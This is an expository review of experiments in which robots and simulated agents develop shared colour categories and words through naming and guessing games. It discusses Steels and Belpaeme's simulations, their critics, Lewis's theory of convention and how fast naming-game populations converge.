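The office also made the agents' task easier because, as Bleys notes, its constant lighting kept perceptual deviation low. A robot in the sun and another in the shade could disagree far more about the colour of the same duck. Both robots were also of the same type, and the recording method excluded scenes containing an object that only one robot could see. A mean deviation of 6.7 is therefore weak evidence that colour naming would work as well with different cameras, outdoors or in a cluttered room.

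Colour also happened to be the property on which the two robots agreed most. Loetzsch compared their readings for seven features, each scaled to run from 0 to 1:

| Feature | Average difference between the robots | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Green–red | 0.03 | 0.98 |
| Yellow–blue | 0.03 | 0.98 |
| Brightness | 0.09 | 0.85 |
| Height | 0.15 | 0.81 |
| Width | 0.14 | 0.68 |
| Position, x | 0.15 | 0.45 |
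| Position, y | 0.19 | 0.20 |

The objects were fairly uniform in colour, so their colour looked much the same from any side. Their brightness varied more because of shadows. A block's width depended on which side faced the camera. Each robot measured position relative to itself, so an object near one robot could be far from the other.

In another experiment, Loetzsch let agents form words for any of these features or for combinations of them. In some runs he gave both agents the same robot's readings, as Bleys had done with colour. Nearly all games eventually succeeded when the agents shared readings, but success fell to between 60 and 70 per cent when they had separate ones, depending on how they divided up each feature. The agents with separate readings never settled on common meanings.

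The outcome of a game sometimes misled the agents about whether they shared a word's meaning. In game 5005, the speaker and the hearer both used "wofoza" for objects in the upper half of the height scale, but the game failed because the hearer's camera did not measure the topic as tall enough. The agents then weakened a meaning they shared. In game 5012, the speaker used "renefi" to mean wide and the hearer took it to mean reddish, but the hearer still chose the right object, so both agents strengthened their different meanings. After 10,000 games, hearers were still adopting a new meaning for a word in 40 per cent of games.

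Besides using different features from the colour experiment, these agents had strict categories, so a word either applied to an object or did not. Hearers in the colour game are more lenient, so a somewhat inaccurate reading usually does no harm.

Wellens and colleagues had already proposed a remedy that extends this leniency to words with several features. An agent links a word to many features with different weights, and the hearer chooses the object that matches best overall, even if some features do not fit. When Loetzsch applied this method to the same recordings, the agents largely agreed on what their words meant. After 10,000 games, all four agents whose vocabularies he shows associated "wedilo" mainly with dark purple or pink objects. The agents also came to rely more on colour and brightness than on position, because words that used colour and brightness worked more often.

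This is better evidence for Loetzsch and Spranger's argument than the colour experiment provides. The method worked when two agents shared a camera but failed when each had its own, and fixing it led to a different account of word meaning. A researcher who tested the method only with shared perceptions would have had no reason to look for a different account.

### Recognising the same object again

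Names for individual objects, unlike colour words, require a robot to recognise a block it has seen before. *The grounded naming game* deals with this problem, and Loetzsch describes in detail an experiment with the same humanoid robots and ten of the objects.

Each agent stored what Loetzsch calls prototypical views, which record an object's typical position, size, brightness and colour. It linked each view to an individual, its private representation of one particular object, and each individual to a name. If two objects in the same scene were both closest to the same stored view, the agent treated them as different objects and created a new view for one of them. This rule works only for objects that appear together. Loetzsch points out that an agent that never saw an orange cube and a red cube of the same size side by side might treat them as a single object with a varying colour.

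Ten agents played 25,000 games and reached a success rate above 95 per cent, but on average each agent represented the ten objects as about 17 individuals. A red block standing upright can look more like an upright orange block than like itself lying down, so agents often had separate names for different views of one object, and many of their words were not proper names.

To correct this, Loetzsch had each pair of agents play two games in a row on successive scenes. If an object changed appearance between the games, the vision software could often track it through the change. The agent could then conclude that both views belonged to one object and merge the two individuals. This reduced the average from 17 individuals to 11, close to the correct number of ten.

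However, success fell to about 90 per cent, because an agent that had merged two views of an object used one name for it, while a partner that had not yet merged them still used two. Some agents also merged views that did not always belong to the same object. When Loetzsch instead had agents merge individuals that had the same name, success stayed above 95 per cent, but the number of individuals fell only to about 15. The agents whose vocabulary came closest to real proper names therefore communicated least successfully.

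The colour game avoids this difficulty because a block has nearly the same average colour whether it is standing or lying down, and the hearer only has to find it in the current scene. Simulated naming games also avoid it, because their objects are ready-made. With real cameras, the naming game needs more complicated agents than the colour game, even though its vocabulary is simpler.

### Playing live

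Live experiments with cameras also have a long history, but they too included help from the experimenters. In the Talking Heads experiment, as Loetzsch describes it, the speaker directly aimed the hearer's camera so that both saw the same part of the whiteboard. An agent pointed to a figure by making the other agent's camera zoom in on it. The agents perceived real figures in real time, but they didn't have to interpret a physical pointing gesture, such as an outstretched arm.

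In the Nao version by Nevens and colleagues, the robots themselves see, speak, listen and point, so misheard words and misjudged gestures can make a game fail. Nevens and colleagues did not set out to measure how much each problem reduces success.

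## How colour categories form, and whether language shapes them

In Bleys's robot experiments, the agents' categories became similar partly because they all saw the same 20 objects. Agents can therefore partly agree without influencing one another. To find out what language contributes, an experimenter needs a comparison group that forms categories without words. Steels and Belpaeme included such groups in their simulations, where every agent perceives a given colour chip in the same way.

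### Games for one agent and for two

Agents without words play the discrimination game, in which a single agent sees a few colours, one of which is the topic. The agent succeeds only if no other colour falls into the same category as the topic, the same strict test that Steels and Belpaeme's speakers have to pass. Because the agent has no partner, it learns only whether its own categories can distinguish the topic from the other colours.

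The guessing game, Steels and Belpaeme's version of the colour naming game, adds a hearer. The speaker names the topic only after succeeding in a discrimination game, and points to it if the hearer fails to identify it. The pointing shows the hearer which colour the speaker meant by the word, which the hearer could not learn by playing alone.

In the basic experiment, ten agents saw four chips at a time, drawn at random from the set of 1,269 and at least 50 apart in L\*a\*b\* space. The draw was random so that the agents would have no clusters of common colours to learn from. This tested whether they could coordinate their categories without help from the environment.

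### How a category grows

The categories in these simulations are more flexible than a single prototype. Each consists of one or more "locally reactive units", and each unit responds most strongly to one colour, its centre. The response falls off along a bell-shaped (Gaussian) curve:

z(x) = exp(−d² / 2σ²)

Here d is the distance between the colour x and the unit's centre, and σ sets the width of the curve. Steels and Belpaeme fixed σ at 10, so a unit's response is 1 at its centre, 0.61 at a distance of 10 and 0.14 at a distance of 20. At a distance of 50, the minimum between two chips in the same game, the response is practically zero.

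The response of the whole category is the weighted sum of the responses of its units, where each weight w lies between 0 and 1:

y(x) = w₁z₁(x) + w₂z₂(x) + …

A category with several units can cover an irregular region, whereas a single point with a distance rule would always give a sphere. The agent assigns a colour to the category that responds most strongly (winner-take-all), which isn't always the nearest one. For example, if a colour lies 15 from the only unit of category A, which has a weight of 0.3, and 20 from the only unit of category B, which has a weight of 0.9, A's response is about 0.10 and B's is about 0.12, so the agent assigns the colour to B.

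An agent starts with no categories. In its first game it creates one, with a single unit centred on the topic. In its second game this category wins for all four chips, however weak its response, because it has no competitor. The game fails, and the agent needs a second category. From then on, it follows three rules:

- After a success, each unit of the winning category gains weight in proportion to its response to the topic: w becomes w + βz, with β set to 1.
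- After a failure, the agent creates a new category centred on the topic if its success rate is below 95 per cent. Otherwise it adds a unit centred on the topic to the best-matching category it already has.
- After every game, all weights shrink by the same factor, so categories that the agent doesn't use gradually fade.

The 95 per cent threshold keeps the number of categories from growing without end. Once an agent copes well with its surroundings, it adjusts its existing categories instead of adding new ones.

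In the guessing game, a category now gains weight when it has led to a successful exchange, and a hearer that picks the wrong chip adapts its category to the topic. Suppose a speaker uses "fusemo" for a turquoise chip, and a hearer whose "fusemo" category lies among the greens points to a leaf-green one. The speaker then points to the turquoise chip. If the hearer adds a unit there, its category covers turquoise, as the speaker's already did. Categories last if they work between agents and tend to fade if they work for only one. The words for these categories also compete, under a separate set of rules.

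### Three theories and four simulations

Researchers have proposed three main explanations for how people come to share colour categories. Nativists hold that natural selection produced the categories and that people are born with them, so children only have to learn the names. Empiricists hold that each person arrives at much the same categories alone, because people have similar senses, learn in similar ways and live in similar surroundings. In both views, language only supplies the labels. Culturalists argue that bodies and surroundings still leave room for different categories and that people reduce the differences by communicating, so language helps to form the categories it names.

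Belpaeme (2002), in *Factors influencing the origins of colour categories*, the doctoral thesis behind the later article, tested these ideas with four simulations:

| | Without words | With words |
|---|---|---|
| Agents learn their categories | Empiricism: each agent plays discrimination games | Culturalism: agents play guessing games |
| Agents inherit their categories | Nativism: the best discriminators reproduce | The best communicators reproduce |

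In the two simulations of evolution, an agent's "colour genes" specify its categories, which stay fixed for life. The more successful half of each generation survives, and each survivor leaves one copy of itself, which may carry a mutation. A mutation randomly adds or removes a category or a single unit. Mutations are more likely in copies of less successful survivors. Even in the simulation with words, agents inherit only the categories and have to learn the vocabulary.

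This is a deliberately extreme form of nativism. It is widely accepted that human eyes and brains constrain colour categories, and Steels and Belpaeme built some of those constraints into all four simulations through the L\*a\*b\* space. Only their nativist agents inherit the categories themselves.

In the thesis, Belpaeme argued that learning, a shared environment and shared labels could explain why people agree on colour categories, without assuming universal innate ones. Three years later, the article took no position on people but recommended learning through language as the best design for robots.

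### Many solutions to the same task

All four methods gave agents usable categories. After 1,000 games, individual learners succeeded in nearly 100 per cent of discrimination games, while agents with the same number of randomly created categories would have succeeded in about 26 per cent. In the guessing game, communicative success rose to about 90 per cent. It seldom reaches 100 per cent because some chips lie on the border between two categories, and two agents may use different words for them.

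Learning was much faster than evolution. In another test, Steels and Belpaeme started the agents with seven colours, including black and white, and later added four intermediate ones. Learners recovered within about two dozen games, whereas evolving populations took about 20 generations, which would be some 400 years in a group of ten humans.

These success rates don't reveal whether the agents had the same categories. For that, Steels and Belpaeme used category variance, a measure of how far the agents' category sets lie apart. To compare two agents, A and B, they take the distance from each of A's categories to the nearest of B's, do the same in the other direction, and add everything up. They then divide the total by the product of the two numbers of categories:

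D(A, B) = (sum of nearest distances from A to B + sum of nearest distances from B to A) / (kA × kB)

Here kA and kB are the numbers of categories the two agents have. The category variance of a population is the average of D over all pairs of agents, and is zero when all the agents have identical category sets. To compare two populations, Steels and Belpaeme average D over all pairs with one agent from each.

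They ran each of three simulations five times, changing only the random numbers. The last column gives the average variance within populations divided by the average variance between them, so a value near 1 means that members of the same population are no more alike than members of different populations.

| | Within a population | Between populations | Ratio of averages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual learning, no words | 9.2 to 9.8 | 10.1 to 11.3 | 0.88 |
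| Learning with words | 0.30 to 0.55 | 3.8 to 6.1 | 0.08 |
| Genetic evolution, no words | 0.05 to 0.40 | 3.7 to 6.3 | 0.05 |

Agents that learned alone differed almost as much from members of their own population as from members of another. They never interacted, so interaction can't explain why they were slightly more similar within a population. A possible explanation is that the simulation drew two agents for each game, and both may have seen the same chips.

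The results for individual learners also show that the task has many good solutions. The agents all had the same perception, learning rules and supply of chips, and nearly all succeeded, but with different categories. When agents used words, each population settled on one shared solution, which differed between populations. The same happened with evolving agents, which came to share categories because after some generations they all descended from a few successful ancestors.

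A population could also pass its words and categories on to new agents. Steels and Belpaeme replaced one agent in a population of five with a newcomer at regular intervals. Newcomers failed at first but soon learned them, and the population remained successful unless the replacements came too quickly.

### How the number of categories affects the measure

Category variance falls as the number of categories rises, even if the agents' categories match no better, which matters for the comparison in the table. Suppose each of one agent's categories lies 20 from the other agent's nearest category, and vice versa. If each agent has five categories, D is 10 × 20 / 25 = 8. If each has ten, D is 20 × 20 / 100 = 4.

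Steels and Belpaeme acknowledge this and treat the measure as meaningful only in comparisons. But they plot the number of categories only for the populations without words, so a reader can't correct for it directly. Language may have lowered the variance simply by giving agents more categories. The numbers and weights of the units inside each category also affect the measure.

A larger number of categories could hardly explain the whole difference. The average variance within populations falls from 9.5 without words to 0.43 with them, and agents would need about 22 times as many categories for that alone to produce the fall. That is implausible for agents that only ever have to tell apart four well-separated chips.

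The variance between populations better indicates how large the distortion is. Two populations that never met cannot have coordinated their categories, yet the average variance between them is 10.8 without words and 5.1 with words. Something other than coordination must have halved it, such as more categories, smaller weights or more even spacing. The evolving populations also average 5.1, although they had no words. If the same factor of two applies within populations, the corrected variance for agents with words is about 0.9, still a tenth of the variance for agents without words.

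The ratios in the table avoid most of the problem because they compare populations produced in the same way, which should have similar numbers of categories. They show the same large effect, so the guessing game did make the agents' categories much more alike, even if the raw variances overstate how much.

### Colours from photographs

Random chips are a harsh test of empiricism because they lack the regularities from which empiricists expect people to learn. Steels and Belpaeme therefore repeated the discrimination game with two sets of 25,000 pixels. One came from photographs of animals, plants and landscapes, and the other from photographs of streets, buildings, shops and traffic. In both sets, dull colours were common and vivid ones rare. For comparison, they also used 25,000 random samples of Munsell chips.

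Agents that learned alone from the photographs had more similar categories than those that learned from the chips, and many of their categories were close to grey. Steels and Belpaeme then replaced the discrimination game with a standard clustering method that another researcher had used to support the empiricist view. Categories from the photographs had about half the variance of categories from the random colours. Each agent had 11 categories in this test, so differences in number cannot have affected the result.

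The remaining variance came partly from chance, since each agent saw a different sample of pixels. The categories also depended on the choice of colour space. When Steels and Belpaeme extracted five categories from the same natural colours in L\*a\*b\* and in L\*u\*v\*, a related space, the two sets differed considerably. They conclude that relying on the environment alone to coordinate robots would be risky, because robots' cameras and settings always differ a little.

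The article appeared in *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* alongside commentaries by other researchers. In one commentary, the psychologist James Hampton objected that isolated pixels leave out most of the regularities people could use. People see colours on objects. Lemons are usually yellow, blood is red, and a poisonous mushroom may differ from an edible one in shape and smell as well as colour. In a simulation that included such associations, individual learners might form more similar colour categories, and the experiments with photographs cannot rule that out.

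### Whether words were responsible

Steels and Belpaeme say that their agents develop sufficiently shared categories only because language influences how the categories form. This claim is stronger than the finding that language makes categories more alike, and commentators criticised it on several grounds.

Thomas Wachtler, who studies colour vision, thought the result almost trivial. Nothing in the simulated colour space favours one set of categories over another, so any link between the agents will make their categories more alike. In the guessing game, agents hear each other's words, but they also see each other point, find out whether they understood each other, and strengthen the categories that worked. Comparing it with the discrimination game cannot show which of these links made the categories more alike.

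Paul Vogt and Andrew Smith studied agents that hear words in many different situations and work out the meanings from which colours tend to be present, without being told whether they guessed correctly. These agents develop a shared vocabulary, but slowly. In unpublished experiments that Vogt and Smith mention in their commentary, the agents' categories varied much more than those of agents in guessing games. Hearing words is apparently not enough to align categories, and most of the alignment seems to come from feedback on guesses.

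Steels and Belpaeme accept this in their reply and call feedback between language and category formation essential. They add that in an earlier experiment with real robots, agents that learned without such feedback did not share their categories well enough to communicate. "Language" in their conclusion therefore means the whole cycle of naming, pointing and correction. Two other commentators, Derek Harter and Shulan Lu, asked whether simpler social interaction might be enough. An experiment in which agents pointed and corrected each other without using words would show how much the words add.

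Genetic evolution is a counterexample to the claim that only language can produce shared colour categories. Jan Pieter Maes pointed out that it produced them without words, and William Wang and Tao Gong asked why culture was needed if genes were enough. Steels and Belpaeme answered that evolution is too slow when the environment changes, and that inherited categories would not explain why a child of foreign parents picks up the colour distinctions of the community it grows up in. These are good reasons to prefer learning as an explanation, but they do not show that language is the only way shared categories could form.

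The simulated evolution may also have produced shared categories more easily than real evolution would. Chris Westbury and Geoff Hollis noted that the populations were very small, that successful agents never died of old age, and that their offspring mutated less. All three features push a population towards a single set of categories. Oscar Vilarroya objected that genes do not encode traits such as colour categories. Steels and Belpaeme agreed that the model was about as simple as it could be, but argued that it was enough to show how inherited categories could spread.

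Steels and Belpaeme count categories as sufficiently shared if they allow successful communication, which depends on the environment. By that standard, category variance cannot show whether categories formed without language are sufficiently shared. The decisive test would be to let agents form categories alone, give them words afterwards and measure how often they understand each other. Steels and Belpaeme say that adding words afterwards would not work because the categories differ too much, but they give no success rate, which is the most important gap in their argument. With chips at least 50 apart, even rather different categories may often have been good enough for communication.

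Some years later, Bleys returned to the comparison between agents that used language and agents that played only the discrimination game, using his own model of single colour words. He looked at agreement both within one population and across several. He reports that language coordinated the agents' colour systems and also made them more like human ones. The second effect goes beyond the earlier results, in which language made the members of a population agree but separate populations still differed widely.

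### From agents to people

Steels and Belpaeme present their results as showing that the Sapir–Whorf thesis is feasible. The thesis, named after the linguists Edward Sapir and Benjamin Lee Whorf, holds that the language people speak influences how they think about and perceive the world. A simulation can support such a claim by providing a mechanism that works, but it does not show whether people use that mechanism. The commentators cited human evidence on both sides of that question.

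The psychologist Boris Kotchoubey argued that the agents only show how learning to talk affects later talking, and provide no evidence that words change how anything looks. He cited a 1997 study by Davies and Corbett in which Russian and English speakers sorted samples of blue and green. Russian has two basic words for blue, but the Russian speakers did not tend to put light and dark blue in separate groups.

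Jules Davidoff and Claudio Luzzatti thought that the simulations gave language too small a role. They described patients with normal colour vision who, after brain damage, could no longer name colours or sort them into groups. One patient, LEW, would pick a sample and look for an identical one. When he found none, he reluctantly put the sample with its closest match, and he sometimes continued until all the samples were in one pile. Yet he could quickly sort pictures of animals into British and foreign ones.

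If people had a built-in mechanism for forming colour categories, as the agents do, such patients should still be able to form some of their own. Davidoff and Luzzatti conclude that colour categories cannot exist without labels. The agents without words did form categories, but only because the programmers had given them a mechanism for doing so and a game that required it. Steels and Belpaeme reply that in real life people would probably need to distinguish colours only as part of a larger task, such as communicating. They wonder whether choosing food might be another such task, and how the patients would perform at it.

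The two sets of findings are compatible if sorting colours into groups depends on words more than judging their similarity does. Kotchoubey mentions a patient who judged the similarity of greens and blues as healthy people did but could not sort colours by name. Experiments with the agents can't separate these abilities, because the same units determine both how strongly an agent responds to a colour and which category it chooses.

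### Agents that see colours differently

Every agent in these experiments saw colours identically, which is not true of people. In *Sharing perceptually grounded categories in uniform and nonuniform populations*, Jameson accepts this as a reasonable engineering choice but warns against applying the results to human societies.

Her first concern is that all the agents have the colour vision of a standard human observer. This determines which colours seem similar to them and which mixtures of wavelengths look the same. Agents with the eyes of a honeybee or a turtle would form very different categories from the same light.

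Her second concern is that the agents are identical. Human groups include dichromats, who have two working types of colour receptor instead of the usual three and cannot distinguish some colours that look quite different to other people. They still use the same colour words as everyone else, with varying success. Jameson also mentions a society in which many people see no colours at all but share a workable set of colour categories with the rest. She expects that agents in a mixed population might agree more slowly, less reliably or on a different number of categories.

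Steels and Belpaeme answered with a new experiment by Joris Bleys. He compared five populations of 20 identical agents with five populations in which each agent's perception varied at random, with a standard deviation of 10 on each of the three colour axes. Communicative success rose in the same way in both groups, but category variance was 6.45 in the mixed populations and 3.18 in the uniform ones.

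The variance doubled without making communication worse, which is evidence that agents don't need nearly identical categories. But the figures are hard to compare with the earlier ones, because even the identical agents had a variance about seven times the average of 0.43 in the original experiment with words, and Steels and Belpaeme don't explain why. Part of the increase in the mixed populations may also have little to do with coordination. Two agents with different perception will store different numbers for the same chip, so their categories can score as different even if both agents apply them to the same chips.

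The experiment also leaves out colour blindness, the most serious variation in perception that Jameson describes. Take a reddish colour at (50, 40, 20) and a greenish one at (50, −40, 20), which are 80 apart. If an agent's perception shifts both by the same amount, the distance between them doesn't change, and the agent can easily learn to distinguish them. An agent without the green–red axis would record (50, 20) for both. It could not form a category that included one and excluded the other, whatever its partners said or pointed to. Bleys's agents kept all three axes, so their success shows that agents can communicate despite moderate differences in perception, but not that they can do so despite colour blindness.

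Wachtler used colour blindness to argue against any strong influence of language on colour categories. Dichromats use the usual basic colour words but apply them to different regions of colour space. If communication shaped categories as strongly as in the simulations, he argued, dichromats would be constantly frustrated, because they could never adjust their categories to match other people's. Yet many don't notice their condition until they take a colour vision test. Steels and Belpaeme instead argued that if dichromats go unnoticed for years, their categories must be coordinated well enough for everyday use.

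Another commentator, David Bimler, noted that dichromats know red and green are different categories, and even opposite ones, but place reds and greens next to each other when arranging samples by similarity. They do this even though differences in lightness let them tell which is which. They have learned how the two categories are related from other people's use of the words, but this has not made the colours look less alike to them. The agents in a guessing game cannot learn such a fact, because they can only name a colour and cannot say how one colour relates to another.

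## How a shared vocabulary becomes a convention

Agents can have similar colour categories and still use different words for them. In game 500 of the log published by Nevens and colleagues, two agents had almost identical categories for red, but one called it "muzazu" and the other "zuvoba". Neither word suits red better. For everyone to end up saying "muzazu", the agents that say "zuvoba" have to give it up because of what the others say.

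The standard philosophical account of such patterns comes from David Lewis's book *Convention* (1969). Lewis starts from coordination problems, in which people want to match their behaviour and have more than one way of doing so. Drivers on a narrow road all want to pass each other safely, and they can do it by all keeping left or by all keeping right. A regularity in how people act in such a situation is a convention, in Lewis's sense, if:

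- almost everyone conforms to it and expects the others to conform;
- everyone prefers to conform as long as the others do;
- there is an alternative that everyone would have preferred to follow if the others had followed it;
- all this is common knowledge, so that everyone knows it, knows that the others know it, and so on.

Words are a good example of a convention. Steels and Belpaeme point out that English speakers could just as well have called blue "plor", and that the colour categories themselves are partly open to choice. Hawkins, Franke and colleagues, writing in *Psychological Review*, describe languages as solutions to coordination problems, but stress that people constantly give old words new meanings with particular partners.

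Under Lewis's conditions, a shared vocabulary is a convention only if each agent would change its words if the others changed theirs. This excludes a code fixed in advance, such as an unchangeable list of colour words that an engineer gives to every robot. The robots would understand each other, but each would keep to its list even if all the others switched to a different one. Lewis's conditions also exclude mere agreement, where agents agree by coincidence or because they learned from similar data, as happened to some extent with the categories that agents formed separately from photographs. In that case, no agent's behaviour depends on what the others do.

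Agents in a colour naming game can pass that test, but they do not meet all of Lewis's conditions. They have no beliefs about what other agents expect, let alone common knowledge. Each agent has only a score for every link between a word and a category, which rises when the word works and falls when it doesn't. The score partly serves as an expectation, so the word "convention" applies to these agents in a weaker sense.

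### Invention, adoption and alignment

Three operations produce the shared vocabulary. In invention, a speaker that lacks a category or a word creates one. In adoption, a hearer that lacks the speaker's word adds it and links it to a category that fits the topic. In alignment, both agents update their stored knowledge after the game. Nevens and colleagues report that with invention and adoption alone, the agents' categories never align and their vocabularies grow very large, because nothing removes words.

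In Steels and Belpaeme's version, the scores change as follows:

- A new link between a word and a category starts at 0.5.
- After a success, both agents raise the score of the link they used by 0.1.
- They also lower the scores of competing links by 0.1. This is called lateral inhibition.
- After a failure, they lower the score of the link they used by 0.1.

Scores stay between 0 and 1, and an agent uses the link with the highest score. Nevens and colleagues add that an agent deletes a link when its score reaches 0.

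Links can compete when two words share a category, which makes them synonyms, or when one word has two categories, which makes it a homonym. Steels and Belpaeme found that eliminating synonyms requires lateral inhibition, and eliminating homonyms requires lowering scores after failures.

Alignment also changes the categories, because each success moves the prototypes towards the colour just seen. At Bleys's rate of 5 per cent per game, a prototype that starts 20 units away from a colour will be about 10 units away after 14 successful games with that colour. Words spread faster, since an agent can learn a word in a single game.

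### Who weakens which competitor

Steels and Belpaeme and Nevens and colleagues divide the work of lateral inhibition between the speaker and the hearer in opposite ways, and neither article gives a reason. The simulation log that Nevens and colleagues published follows yet another rule:

| After a successful game | Speaker weakens | Hearer weakens |
|---|---|---|
| Steels and Belpaeme | The word's links to other categories | Other words for the category |
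| Nevens and colleagues, article | Other words for the category | The word's links to other categories |
| Nevens and colleagues, log | Other words for the category | Other words for the category |

In game 200 of the log, for example, the hearer correctly understood "salela" as green and then lowered the scores of its four other words for green from 0.5 to 0.4. According to the article, only the speaker should do this. No vocabulary in the log contains a word with two meanings, so the log doesn't show what the program does with homonyms.

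The difference affects how readily an agent adopts the majority's word. Suppose an agent prefers "zuvoba", while its partners all say "muzazu" but understand both words. Under Steels and Belpaeme's rule, each time the agent successfully listens, "muzazu" gains 0.1 and "zuvoba" loses 0.1, so the gap between them narrows by 0.2. Each time it speaks, "zuvoba" gains 0.1 and the gap widens by 0.1. If the agent speaks and listens equally often, it will switch to "muzazu".

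Under the rule in the 2019 article, the gap closes by only 0.1 when the agent listens and widens by 0.2 when it speaks. The agent's preference for "zuvoba" therefore grows until its partners no longer have the word and its own games as a speaker begin to fail. Under the rule in the log, the two effects cancel out, so failed games are again needed to close the gap. Populations converged under all three rules, so the choice of rule probably affects how fast they agree more than whether they agree.

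### A competition between two synonyms

A made-up example with three agents, A, B and C, shows how the scores determine which of two words the agents adopt. All three already have a category for green but no word for it. They follow the rule in the log. Under that rule, a word the speaker has just invented also loses no points when the hearer doesn't know it. Each cell gives an agent's scores for "pelora" and "nikasu", in that order, with a dash for a word the agent doesn't know.

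| Game | What happens | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A invents "pelora" and says it to C, who doesn't know it | 0.5 / – | – / – | 0.5 / – |
| 2 | B invents "nikasu" and says it to C, who doesn't know it | 0.5 / – | – / 0.5 | 0.5 / 0.5 |
| 3 | A says "pelora" to B, who doesn't know it | 0.4 / – | 0.5 / 0.5 | 0.5 / 0.5 |
| 4 | B says "nikasu" to C and succeeds | 0.4 / – | 0.4 / 0.6 | 0.4 / 0.6 |
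| 5 | B says "nikasu" to A, who doesn't know it | 0.4 / 0.5 | 0.4 / 0.5 | 0.4 / 0.6 |
| 6 | A says "nikasu" to C and succeeds | 0.3 / 0.6 | 0.4 / 0.5 | 0.3 / 0.7 |
| 7 | C says "nikasu" to B and succeeds | 0.3 / 0.6 | 0.3 / 0.6 | 0.2 / 0.8 |

After game 5, all three agents prefer "nikasu", including A, which invented "pelora". No agent will say "pelora" again, and every successful game about green lowers its score. It can disappear from all three vocabularies after four more games.

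Chance decided the result in game 4, when B's two words were tied. If B had said "pelora", B and C would both have gone to 0.6 for "pelora" and 0.4 for "nikasu". A knew only "pelora", so all three agents would have preferred that word, and "nikasu" would have died out. The population could therefore have settled on "pelora" and communicated equally well, which is the alternative that Lewis's definition requires.

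### Competition in two simulated populations

In the five-agent run by Nevens and colleagues, the agents reached an average of six categories in just over 100 games. They introduced 13 words, seven of which fell out of use, leaving one word per category.

One of the lost words was "ponuro". After ten games, one agent used it only for bluish objects, but after 40 the agent had also linked it to a reddish category. By game 250 the population had settled on other words for both colours, and the agent had dropped "ponuro". The environment had six distinct colours to tell apart, which largely fixed the number of categories but constrained the choice of words much less.

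The log of the ten-agent simulation gives the scores of only the two players in every hundredth game, so it offers glimpses of the population and not a full record. The scores after each of these games, first for "muzazu" and then for "zuvoba", were as follows:

| Game | Speaker | Hearer |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | Agent 6: – / 0.6 | Agent 1: 0.3 / – |
| 300 | Agent 0: 0.7 / 0.2 | Agent 3: 1.0 / – |
| 400 | Agent 6: 0.5 / 0.7 | Agent 3: 1.0 / – |
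| 500 | Agent 3: 0.9 / – | Agent 8: 0.5 / 1.0 |
| 600 | Agent 6: 0.4 / 0.5 | Agent 0: 1.0 / 0.2 |
| 700 | Agent 4: 1.0 / 0.2 | Agent 8: 0.7 / 0.7 |
| 800 | Agent 2: 1.0 / 0.5 | Agent 8: 0.9 / 0.5 |
| 900 | Agent 8: 1.0 / – | Agent 5: 1.0 / – |
| 1000 | Agent 1: 1.0 / – | Agent 6: 1.0 / – |

Agent 8 switched from "zuvoba" to "muzazu". At game 500, "zuvoba" had the highest possible score in its vocabulary, and the agent had only just learned "muzazu". By game 700 the two words had equal scores, and by game 900 the agent had dropped "zuvoba". Agent 6 took longer to switch. It still preferred "zuvoba" at game 600 but had dropped it by game 1,000. Both agents replaced a word that had worked for them because their partners used another one, as members of a population with a convention should.

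The agents settled on "salela" as the word for green, although "gomudo" had an early lead. Five agents appear in the log between games 400 and 700. Four of them preferred "gomudo", and only agent 0 preferred "salela", with a score of 0.4. Agent 8 had a score of 1.0 for "gomudo" at game 500 but knew only "salela" at game 900. The four agents shown in the last two games all had the same six words, each with a score of 1.0.

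The simulation ran without perceptual deviation, and its colours fell into six tight clusters, which made it easy for the agents to agree on categories. By game 900 the two players' prototypes for green were 0.1 apart, but the prototypes would have been close without any communication, because both players had seen nearly identical greens. The log is therefore better evidence of how agents agree on words than of how they agree on categories.

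### Why one word wins

The scoring rules create a feedback loop. A word succeeds more often when more agents know it, and each success makes the agents involved more likely to use it again. Other agents then hear it more often and learn it too. A word that gains a small lead by chance therefore tends to extend it, although, as "gomudo" shows, it can still lose that lead while the competition is close.

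Agents can reach a shared vocabulary without scoring words. *Sharp transition towards shared vocabularies in multi-agent systems* (Baronchelli, Felici and colleagues, 2006) studies a much simpler model, now known as the minimal naming game. Each agent keeps an unscored list of words for a single object. The speaker picks a word at random from its list, or invents one if the list is empty. If the hearer doesn't know the word, it adds the word to its list. If the hearer knows it, both agents delete all their other words.

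In the model, any agent can meet any other, no two agents ever invent the same word, and both players can tell whether the game succeeded. Because a word can never name two objects, the competition between words for one object doesn't affect the competition for any other, so it is enough to study a single object.

A short argument proves that the agents in this model will eventually agree. Suppose one agent happens to speak twice to each of the others and always picks the same word. The first time, a hearer that doesn't know the word learns it. The second time, the game succeeds and both agents delete all their other words. In a population of N agents, everyone has the same single word after at most 2(N − 1) such games, or 18 games for ten agents.

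This sequence is very unlikely, but it has some probability p above zero from any starting point. The chance that the population has still not agreed after k stretches of that length is at most (1 − p)ᵏ, which approaches zero as k grows. Once all agents have the same single word, further games cannot change it.

Nevens and colleagues cite another proof for the naming game, *How to reach linguistic consensus* (De Vylder and Tuyls, 2006). A proof about names for given objects does not automatically cover the colour game, where agents also create and move categories. The short argument above also depends on speakers choosing at random among their words, but speakers in the colour game always say the word with the highest score.

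### How long agreement takes

The argument gives no realistic estimate of the time needed, so Baronchelli and colleagues measured it in simulations. Early on, when two agents that know no words meet, they invent one, so a population of N agents produces about N/2 different words. By the same calculation, ten agents naming six colours should produce about 30 words. The log of the ten-agent colour game happens to show exactly 30, although the full run may have produced more.

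The words then spread, and each agent's list grows. A rough calculation shows when the growth stops. If each agent knows k of the N/2 words, the hearer knows the speaker's word with a probability of about k ÷ (N/2), or 2k/N. A failure adds one word to the population's lists, while a success removes about 2k. Most games still fail at this stage, so gains and losses balance when

1 ≈ (2k/N) × 2k, which gives k ≈ √N / 2

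The longest lists therefore grow with the square root of the population size, N. The number of games needed for agreement grows roughly as N^1.5, so a population 100 times as large needs about 1,000 times as many games in total, but only ten times as many per agent.

For most of that time, the success rate stays low. Before the final stage, it is about 3t/N² after t games. With 1,000 agents, it is only about 6 per cent after 20,000 games, when each agent has played about 40. Then one word takes over quickly. The time this takes grows as N^1.25, so it is a smaller share of the whole process in larger populations. Baronchelli and colleagues compare the result with the S-shaped curve by which new words often spread among people.

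These figures hold when everyone can meet everyone. Baronchelli (2017), in *A gentle introduction to the minimal Naming Game*, reviews results for agents that can talk only to certain neighbours:

| Who can talk to whom | Games needed grow as | Ten times as many agents need |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone to everyone | N^1.5 | About 32 times as many games |
| Neighbours on a line | N³ | 1,000 times as many |
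| Neighbours on a flat grid | N² | 100 times as many |
| Networks with few contacts each but short paths between agents | About N^1.4 | About 25 times as many |

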